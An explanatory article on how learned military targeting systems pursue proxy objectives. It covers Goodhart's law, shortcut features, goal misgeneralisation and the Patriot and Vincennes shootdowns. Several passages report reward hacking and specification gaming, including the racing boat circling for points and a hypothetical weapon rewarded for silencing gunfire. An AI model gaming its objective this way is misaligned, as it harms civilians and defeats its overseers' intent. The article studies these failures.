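# Proxy objectives and unintended behaviour in learned military systems

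## How a learned system comes to pursue the wrong target

Armed forces use software to find targets, rank them for a human operator and steer some weapons towards them without further instruction. Some of this software is rule-based, meaning it follows conditions that people wrote and can read. Other software is learned, meaning engineers fitted its behaviour to data or a score instead of writing it out as rules.

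Fitting a model requires a quantity that a computer can calculate. A commander wants to weaken the enemy at acceptable risk to friendly troops, within the law, and with as little harm to civilians as possible. This intended objective is harder to calculate, so engineers replace it with a proxy objective, which is something measurable such as agreement with the labels on a set of photographs or the points an agent earns in a simulator. Engineers use the proxy because improving it usually serves the intended objective too. When it doesn't, a learned system can score well on every measure its makers track and still pick out the wrong people.

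The law of war sets part of the intended objective. The rule of distinction permits parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at military objectives, combatants, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians.

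A label such as "military vehicle" is relevant only to distinction. Software that never confuses a lorry with a rocket launcher gives no information about a family sheltering beside the launcher, so its accuracy doesn't show whether an attack would be proportionate. A photograph also can't show whether anyone took the trouble to check the target.

### How each kind of system arrives at "attack this"

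An air-defence program might contain a written rule that classifies any object as a hostile missile if it descends steeply, exceeds a certain speed and returns no identification signal. When an object meets these conditions, the program displays "hostile" on a screen or fires. Steep descent is only a proxy for hostility, so written rules rely on proxies too. But unlike with a learned system, an investigator can open the code afterwards and find the condition that was met.

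A learned recogniser is software trained to sort objects in an image into categories. Its makers start with training data, such as several thousand aerial photographs, to each of which a person or a database has attached a label such as "tank" or "civilian lorry". The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a photograph and puts out a probability for each label. A loss function expresses the mismatch between output and label as a single number. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the model gives a photographed tank a 0.2 chance of being a tank, the loss is about 1.6, and at 0.9 it is about 0.1. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the average loss. Engineers then choose a probability threshold, perhaps 0.8, above which the software flags the object. In a decision-support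 system, which proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, the flag goes to an analyst. In an autonomous weapon, it may go straight to the guidance system.

Agents that act over time usually learn from a reward rather than a loss. The agent tries out moves in a simulator, a reward function awards or deducts points, and training favours the policy, or way of acting, that collects the most points in the long run. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, treats loss and reward as roughly the same thing with the sign reversed, since engineers minimise loss and maximise reward.

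Their brief also separates three levels that are easy to confuse. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula the designer writes down, perhaps with a penalty for slowness and another for coming close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does once it is in use. Errors can arise between the first and second levels or between the second and third. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the same point more formally, arguing that the trained system does not fully satisfy its learning objective, which was at best a proxy for the goal. Many fielded products combine learned models with explicit rules, as Rudner and Toner note, so "learned" and "rule-based" often describe parts of one system.

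### The intended objective U and the proxy V

For each behaviour x available to the system, U(x) is how well x serves the intended objective and V(x) is its score on the proxy. Training searches these behaviours for the one with the highest V, and the designers hope that it also has a high U.

A proxy V can differ from the intended objective U without doing damage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if V equals aU + b, with a positive, both rank behaviours identically and so select the same one. They also show that if V differs from U by at most ε for every behaviour open to the system, the behaviour that scores highest on V falls short of the best possible U by at most 2ε. This is because V can overstate the selected behaviour by at most ε and understate the best one by at most ε. The bound depends on the limit holding for every available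 behaviour. Engineers know how far V departs from U only for the behaviours they have tested, while the search covers all of them and tends to select those that V overrates.

In an invented example, an army trains a recogniser on photographs of 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and measures its accuracy as the share of vehicles it classifies correctly. Military drivers hide from aircraft, so 90 of the 100 military vehicles are parked under trees, compared with 90 of the 900 civilian ones. The recogniser learns to classify any vehicle under trees as military. It gets 90 military and 810 civilian vehicles right, an accuracy of 90%. The army then uses it in a hot village with the same mix of vehicles, where 540 of the 900 civilian vehicles are parked under trees for shade. The recogniser still identifies 90 military vehicles, but it classifies only 360 civilian ones correctly, so its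 accuracy falls to 45%. Of the 630 vehicles it flags as military, 540, or six in seven, are civilian.

The army could instead use one of two other recognisers, also hypothetical. The first goes by hull shape. It finds 80 of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 100 civilian ones, regardless of where they are. The second misclassifies one vehicle in ten at random.

| Recogniser (invented) | Accuracy in training | Civilian vehicles flagged in training | Accuracy in the village | Civilian vehicles flagged in the village |
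|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by shade | 90% | 90 | 45% | 540 |
| Goes by hull shape | 88% | 100 | 88% | 100 |
| Errs at random | 90% | 90 | 90% | 90 |

An army that chooses between shade and shape by the higher V will choose shade. Shade puts ten more military vehicles on the target list than shape does, but also 440 more civilian ones, which is a loss in U under almost any weighting of the two. Accuracy was a weak proxy from the start, since a program that flagged nothing would also have scored 90%.

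The village is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. Whether such a shift causes a failure depends on whether the system relies on the feature that changed. The shape recogniser did not rely on it, so it kept working after the same change.

The bottom row shows a recogniser with ordinary random error, which is a different problem. Its training figures match those of the shade recogniser exactly, but its errors vary from one look to the next, so repeated looks help. A majority vote over three independent looks at each vehicle cuts its error rate from 10% to 2.8%. The shade recogniser gives the same wrong answer every time it looks at a family car under a tree.

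Even random error can do harm when software selects only the highest-scoring options from a long list. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team chosen only by height. Taller players tend to be better, but those selected will on average be less able than the general trend suggests. The size of the harm depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. The harm is slight when discrepancies are normally distributed, but when very large discrepancies are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, higher scores at the top of the list go with worse results.

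The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical account of one mechanism. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. The paper's example is a website where the attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility, U, is the sum of the four, and their squares may not add up to more than 100. The machine's objective, V, counts only revenue and engagement. As the system raises V, U climbs at first, levels off and then drops, because the system keeps moving resources out of the attributes that V omits.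 An even split gives each attribute 5 and U a value of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, the highest V puts about 7.1 into each of the two counted attributes and nothing into the others, which lowers U to about 14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under such conditions, the loss has no limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, as civilian safety plainly can. They assume a machine that keeps changing the world until V can rise no further, which fits an agent directing a campaign much better than a system that classifies photographs.

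Optimising a proxy can raise true performance at first and then lower it, but this is far from inevitable. Researchers call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, it scores the truly worse one higher, a definition that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that no proxy of any interest is guaranteed to be free of such pairs. Theory alone therefore makes the decline look nearly universal, but a pair can exist without training ever reaching it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often the decline occurs in small artificial worlds such as grids and branching trees. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing force. Across 30,400 data points, true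 performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which is common enough to worry about. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not estimate how often proxies that engineers have thought about will fail.

### Four routes to the gap

The gap between U and V can come from a label proxy, a shortcut feature, a misspecified reward or an organisation that counts the wrong thing. These causes need different remedies, so they should be clearly distinguished.

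A label proxy is a label that records something easier to obtain than the fact it is taken to stand for. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives two reasons why people use one: the fact can't be observed, as with crimes that never come to light, or measuring it is too expensive. The best-documented case is an American program that selected patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that it predicted future spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients who were just as ill, so the program scored them as healthier. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that replacing the proxy would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have passed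 the program because it predicted cost well.

A label proxy errs in a consistent direction, so more data teach the model to reproduce the error more faithfully, whereas random labelling mistakes average out. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) examines programs that predict arrest as a stand-in for crime. If two people have identical arrest records and one lives in a heavily policed district, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the district to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime. If the labels differed from the truth only by independent noise, the extra information would generally have helped. The result rests on a proof and on simulated offences,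 because nobody has the true figures. With label proxies in general, the data alone cannot reveal the mismatch, as *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) points out, so finding it requires someone who knows what the label was supposed to mean.

A model can learn a shortcut feature even when every label is correct. A shortcut feature is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with the target, like the shade in the invented example. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes changed places, because it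 had learned their location. They also describe a program that detected pneumonia on X-rays but did poorly at new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

Engineers normally hold back a random part of their data and test the model on it. This test detects overfitting, where a model has fitted quirks of its training examples that do not recur in the held-back ones, but it cannot detect a shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well on the held-back data. Collecting more data from the same places in the same way does not help either. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

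Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a goal that fits its training conditions but turns out to be wrong elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though the reward had been correct throughout. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) stresses that such an agent remains competent in unfamiliar conditions, unlike a system that breaks down or acts at random. In a weapon, this would be the worse failure, because a machine that flies well towards the wrong house is more dangerous to a village than one that crashes into a hillside.

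A misspecified reward is wrong in training as well as in use. The same paper lists three forms, illustrated here with invented military examples. The reward may cover the right things in the wrong proportions, as when the penalty for civilian harm is too small relative to the points for destroying a launcher. It may use a measure that does not match the intended goal, such as counting a vanished heat signature as a disabled crew. Or it may cover only part of what matters, such as harm within view of the camera. Scoring well on such a reward in a way its designers did not want is called specification gaming or reward hacking. Rudner and Toner cite a boat in a racing game that earned the most points by circling endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, without finishing the race.

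Making a learned system more capable does not correct a wrong target. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker agents did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses this result in its discussion of legal controls on AI. The published examples involving weapons are mostly thought experiments. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that is rewarded for reducing the sound of gunfire and goes on to attack building sites and firework displays. The paper cites no weapon that has done this. Such a reward would be so loosely specified that destroying the army's own microphones would satisfy it equally well.

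Such behaviour is often called emergent, meaning that nobody programmed or requested it and that it arose through training or interaction with the environment. Colijn and Podar treat emergence as a reason to think autonomous weapons cannot be reliably controlled. Sienicki and Sienicki use the word only as a description, which is safer because an unforeseen tactic may be acceptable and the word does not identify a cause. For example, the shade rule and the boat's circling were both emergent, but they need very different fixes.

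An organisation that measures the wrong thing can cause a system to pursue the wrong target even when the software has no fault. Rudner and Toner describe managers who want staff to understand a subject and require everyone to attend a yearly course, which employees sit through but mostly ignore. Suppose a headquarters judges a targeting cell by the number of vehicles it nominates, and expects 300 from an area that contains 100 military vehicles. If the cell meets that quota, at least 200 of the nominated vehicles will be civilian, however good the recogniser is. The analysts will meet the quota by lowering the recogniser's threshold, so it will flag vehicles that it correctly rates as unlikely to be military.

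### What a perfect score would have done

These routes can combine in one system. After a strike, people usually first say that "the AI made a mistake", which could describe any of these routes or a random error. It is more useful to ask whether a system that met its stated objective perfectly would still have caused the harm. In the cases of the cost-predicting health program, the boat and the quota of 300, it would have, so the fault lies in the objective. A person chose that objective, which matters for the alleged responsibility gap, in which a machine does wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible. If a recogniser errs at random, meeting its objective perfectly would have prevented the harm, so the remedy is better engineering.

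Whether a perfect system would still have misclassified the shaded civilian vehicles depends on exactly what the objective was. If it was to classify vehicles correctly wherever the army might go, a perfect system would have cleared all 540 of them. If it was only to score well on the photographs the army had collected, a system with a perfect score could still have misclassified them. If every military vehicle in those photographs had stood under trees and every civilian one in the open, the rule "parked under trees" would have scored 100%. So when we ask whether meeting the objective perfectly would still have caused the harm, we have to use the objective as its makers wrote it down and tested it.

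## Failures under written rules in Patriot and Aegis

Armed forces that followed written rules have shot down aircraft they should have left alone. The best-documented cases involve two American air-defence systems. Patriot, which fires missiles from the ground, destroyed a British jet and an American one during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The cruiser USS Vincennes was equipped with Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 civilians. In the British case, Patriot correctly applied a badly designed rule. The official inquiry into the Iran Air case found that Aegis tracked the airliner accurately but the crew misread its data.

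### How Patriot classified a Tornado as a missile

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a US Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry, Patriot's software compared each object's flight profile and other characteristics with criteria that people had programmed. The Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an identification signal and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the two men aboard.

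Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. Once the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

The British summary gives no numerical thresholds for the criteria. The Cove's *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities*, an Australian Army article, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the things the software analysed. It also puts the time from classification to impact at three minutes, a figure absent from the British summary.

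### Tracing the error to its causes

The RAF board had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses, so it could compare the flight with the programmed criteria. It found that the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

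This fault lay in the rule, since software that applied it perfectly would still have classified the Tornado as a missile. But narrower criteria might have excluded a real missile of a type nobody expected Iraq to have.

The board then examined why the identification check had failed to stop the attack. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a signal to an aircraft and listens for an automatic reply. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and an encrypted form, Mode 4, also existed. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. The board suspected that this had made the codes harder to obtain.

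The aircraft had a second fault. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The board ruled out the possibility that the navigator had switched the equipment off. It concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the attack. Patriot's rule treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile, a proxy that fails whenever a friendly aircraft's transponder breaks.

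The crew were the last check, but instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had focused on generic threats more than on Iraqi ones or false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In 2004 the head of the Army's air-defence branch asked researchers to look into such behaviour. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* quotes his concern about "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist, also attributes the 2003 shootdowns to both human and machine failures.

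The Defense Science Board's task force found the same weaknesses across the Patriot force. Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing had already rated electronic identification as having "low reliability".

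The task force also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, suited this war badly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot also mistakenly shot down two friendly jets, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but almost one in five of the eleven targets in the task force's account. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a rule that rarely misclassifies an aircraft can be wrong in a large share of the attacks it prompts.

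Because investigators could separate the causes, they could propose a remedy for each.

| Weakness | Proposed change | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria too broad | Base them on the known threat from Iraq | RAF board of inquiry |
| Tornado's IFF failed without warning | Check every aircraft's reply after take-off; make the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure | Head of RAF Strike Command |
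| Mode 4 unreliable across the force | Find and fix the fault; add safe return corridors for aircraft | Defense Science Board |
| Crews relied on a largely automatic system | Give operators more control, with new software, displays and training | Defense Science Board |

By May 2004 the British were carrying out their recommendations. The US Army said it was making "hardware modifications, software changes, and updates to tactics, techniques, and procedures", according to a statement quoted by MIT Technology Review. It is unclear from that wording whether the Army narrowed the criteria that the RAF board had criticised.

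### The second jet

The rules were readable, but the account of the second shootdown is not as clear. On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, drawing on a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and identified itself as the target. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

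The two batteries were tracking the same aircraft with the same kind of equipment, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the operators took it to be. Central Command's summary gave no reason for the original misclassification. Theodore Postol, a missile specialist at MIT, suggested to MIT Technology Review that radar interference between nearby batteries was part of the problem. If so, placing a second battery close by could have helped cause the error it seemed to confirm. This remains a hypothesis, and the Defense Science Board's task force warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. Investigators can use a written rule to explain a misclassification only if they also know what data the rule received.

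### What Aegis displayed to the crew of the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The airliner was in the air for seven minutes. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the report of the official inquiry, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team had the ship's magnetic tapes, which naval analysts used to reconstruct, second by second, the aircraft's path and many of the operators' button presses.

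The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor. It was at 13,500 feet and 383 knots when the first missile hit. Throughout the flight it replied in IFF Mode III, which civilian aircraft use and military aircraft can use too. The crew, however, believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

The first mistake was to identify the airliner as an F-14. The operator responsible for identification selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF indicator accepted replies only from a chosen area, which stayed over the airport because it did not follow the selected aircraft unless he moved it by hand. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent a reply in Mode II, a military mode, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried it to the ship.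 The code matched one that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, so the operator announced an F-14. Another crew member then labelled the track as an F-14 on a large screen.

The second mistake came when the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away and the ship's tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the cause, in which someone convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have called out the shrinking range and others had heard it as altitude, or that he might have swapped the two figures on his readout.

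The design of the displays made such a slip harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain could not show current altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at the consoles. The senior air-warfare officer had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it before passing on the coordinator's report. Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

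The tapes also let investigators correct an error that several of the crew shared. These men recalled the airliner's altitude as about 7,800 feet at or near the moment of firing. The airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea.

However, the recordings did not capture what the captain and the two officers beside him had selected on their displays. According to a later explanation in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the captain asked about the airliner using its old track number, 4474, which the computer had by then reassigned to a descending US Navy jet. An airport's history page is weak evidence, but Fogarty's timeline partly fits. The ship first reported the airliner as 4474 and then as 4131, and about two minutes before the launch the tapes show 4474 assigned to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. That aircraft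 was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the ship later reported for the airliner. If the explanation is right, the system contributed to the error by reusing a track number.

### Whether the misreading was decisive

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. Even without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

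Crowe's argument deserves some caution because it helps to excuse the crew, but it draws attention to another written rule. As the airliner crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" under an instruction that censors removed from the published report. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the aircraft, much as Patriot's criteria did on the Tornado. The crew also counted the airliner's silence against it. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the international distress frequency, and he criticised the warnings for not making clear which aircraft they addressed.

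Recent experience would have encouraged suspicion. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Those figures cover only aircraft that the ships chose to challenge, so they are a poor guide to overall air traffic. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air-traffic centre in the region in one week that July. The nearby frigate USS Sides tracked the same airliner, and two of the frigate's crew recalled identifying it as a civilian flight. The frigate's captain judged the airliner no threat, though its course would not have taken it directly over his ship.

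Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the large screens, make the IFF patch follow the selected aircraft, and quote an aircraft's own code in warnings. These proposals treated the errors partly as a design problem, although Time summed up his leaked findings in 1988 under the headline *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. *Machine Failing* (2024) goes further, arguing from both the Vincennes and Patriot that flaws in acquiring and developing military software contribute to accidents. Misidentification at sea continues. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea (Defense-Aerospace, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, 2025).

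### Who answered for the deaths

No one faced punishment for any of the three shootdowns of 1988 and 2003. In the Tornado case, Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted" in the F/A-18 case. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

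In the Tornado case, written rules helped to clear the Patriot crew because investigators could check their conduct against them. The question of blame then moves to the people who wrote the criteria, approved the rules of engagement or left Mode 4 unrepaired after exercises had exposed its faults. Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's names any such person. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, which spread the blame across two armed forces. The main cause was also open to dispute, since Central Command attributed the misidentification to the British aircraft's failed transponder, while the RAF board also faulted the American criteria. If a learned system made a similar error, investigators might have no written criteria to examine.

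After the Vincennes inquiry, Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no action against anyone. Crist still issued the senior air-warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain. It would not have gone on the officer's record. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. He advised against the letter, and the defence secretary had it withdrawn. The United States compensated the victims' families in 1996 without fully acknowledging responsibility, according to EBSCO's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iranian Civilian Plane*.

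## Target recognition trained on images and Ukrainian strike footage

In a well-known computer science story, the US Army hoped to find camouflaged tanks with a neural network, a learned model built from layers of simple calculations. In a common version, researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

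The tank experiment probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected versions of the story going back to the early 1990s and found that they contradict one another. The tanks were photographed in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others. In other versions, the network learned to detect the time of day, or a difference in how a laboratory had developed two rolls of film. Nobody has found an original report of the experiment. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called it a "legend" in one 1992 text and omitted the word in another from the same year.

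Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a layered classifier to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to make the final reports secret. Neither his recollection nor the team's 1964 paper mentions a failure, and an earlier study for the project had looked at a filter that removes overall brightness, which would have made sunshine a poor clue. Gwern thinks the failure probably entered the story through the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who suggested at a conference in the 1960s that a tank-finding network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Outsiders couldn't check his suggestion because the results were secret.

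Gwern also argues that the story exaggerates the problem and that writers should use real examples instead. Radar images of military vehicles are a good example because researchers have measured how much of a recogniser's score comes from the ground around the vehicle.

### Recognising a vehicle from the grass around it

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects, and it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, the main public test for software that recognises vehicles in such images has been MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. In the standard test, engineers train a network on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks identify about 99% of the test images correctly.

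In the preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested how much recognition accuracy depends on the vehicle itself. The images were 128 pixels square, with the vehicle in the centre. Shaya trained one network on whole images and another of the same type on images with a 96-pixel black square over the middle, which left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Over three training runs, the first network averaged 99.1% on whole images and the second averaged 73.3% on the frames, where guessing would have given 10%.

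So a network can identify most of the vehicles from the grass alone. That doesn't prove that a network trained on whole images uses the grass, because Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of image. A third network, which received only the central 64-pixel square containing the vehicle, scored 98.5%, so the vehicle was also enough for identification.

To find out which parts of an image a network uses, researchers have to change the images after training. In one of two such studies cited by Shaya, Belloni and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they blacked out the ground, and to 27% when they blacked out the vehicle. Some of the fall to 33% may be due to the black patches, which were not in the training images. In the other study, Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping in different ground, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and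 60%.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the reliance in another way. They divided each image into the target (T), its radar shadow (H) and the surrounding ground, or clutter (C). They then used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result fairly among its members. Let v(S) be the network's score for the correct vehicle when it receives only the regions in S, with random noise in place of the others. The contribution of the clutter is then

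φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,H) − v(H)] + ⅓[v(C,T,H) − v(T,H)]

Each bracket is the change in the score when the clutter is added to the regions already present. The weights average this change over every possible order of adding the three regions.

Li and colleagues tested eight networks and found that clutter contributed between 27% and 50% of the result. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, relied most on clutter, and the vehicle itself contributed only 27% of that network's result. As with the invented recogniser that relied on shade, a buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the network with the worst shortcut.

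The vehicles all stood on flat grassland, but vegetation reflects radar differently depending on its height, density and wetness, so the ground looked slightly different from vehicle to vehicle. The same differences appear in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues randomised how bright the ground was relative to the vehicle, the networks relied on the ground less, although the larger networks still picked up its texture. Schumacher and colleagues had warned in 2004 that the training and test images shared the same ground, but MSTAR remained the standard test.

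MSTAR scores have another weakness that matters more for the rule of distinction. The dataset includes a decoy object, but *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that the vast majority of studies leave it out. Their accuracy figures therefore don't measure whether a network can reject objects that aren't targets. A network that always answers with one of ten military names can score 99% without ever being tested on a civilian vehicle such as a school bus.

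### New places and new angles

Shaya repeated the tests on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of about 97,000 radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, collected in five scenes instead of a single field. With the vehicle blacked out, the network still identified its type correctly 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Shaya then trained the network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on a factory, an urban area and woodland.

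| What the network received | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Central square with the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network did better on the new scenes without the outer background, so the background had been causing some of its errors. But removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points of accuracy that the network had lost. The central square was 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle only 45, so about two-thirds of the square was still ground. Some of the remaining loss may come from that ground, and some from how nearby walls or trees change the way vehicles appear to radar.

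Training on more radar images did not remove the shortcut. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the other network on the standard test, which uses whole MSTAR images, but scored six points higher than that network when the vehicle was removed.

Accuracy also falls when the viewing angle changes. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. The loss can be greater when only some vehicle types lack images from the test angle. In one experiment, 30 of the 40 types had training images from that angle, while the other ten had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9% of the images of those ten, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images from the test angle. It misidentified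 89.5% of them as one of the other 30 types. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to treat the appearance of the viewing angle as a clue to the type of vehicle.

An army could create the same gap without noticing if it photographed enemy launchers from the air and civilian lorries mostly from the roadside. A recogniser trained on both sets could learn to label anything seen from above as a launcher.

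The US Air Force saw a similar failure in a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official, described in 2021. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program had worked well with data from one sensor, which looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%.

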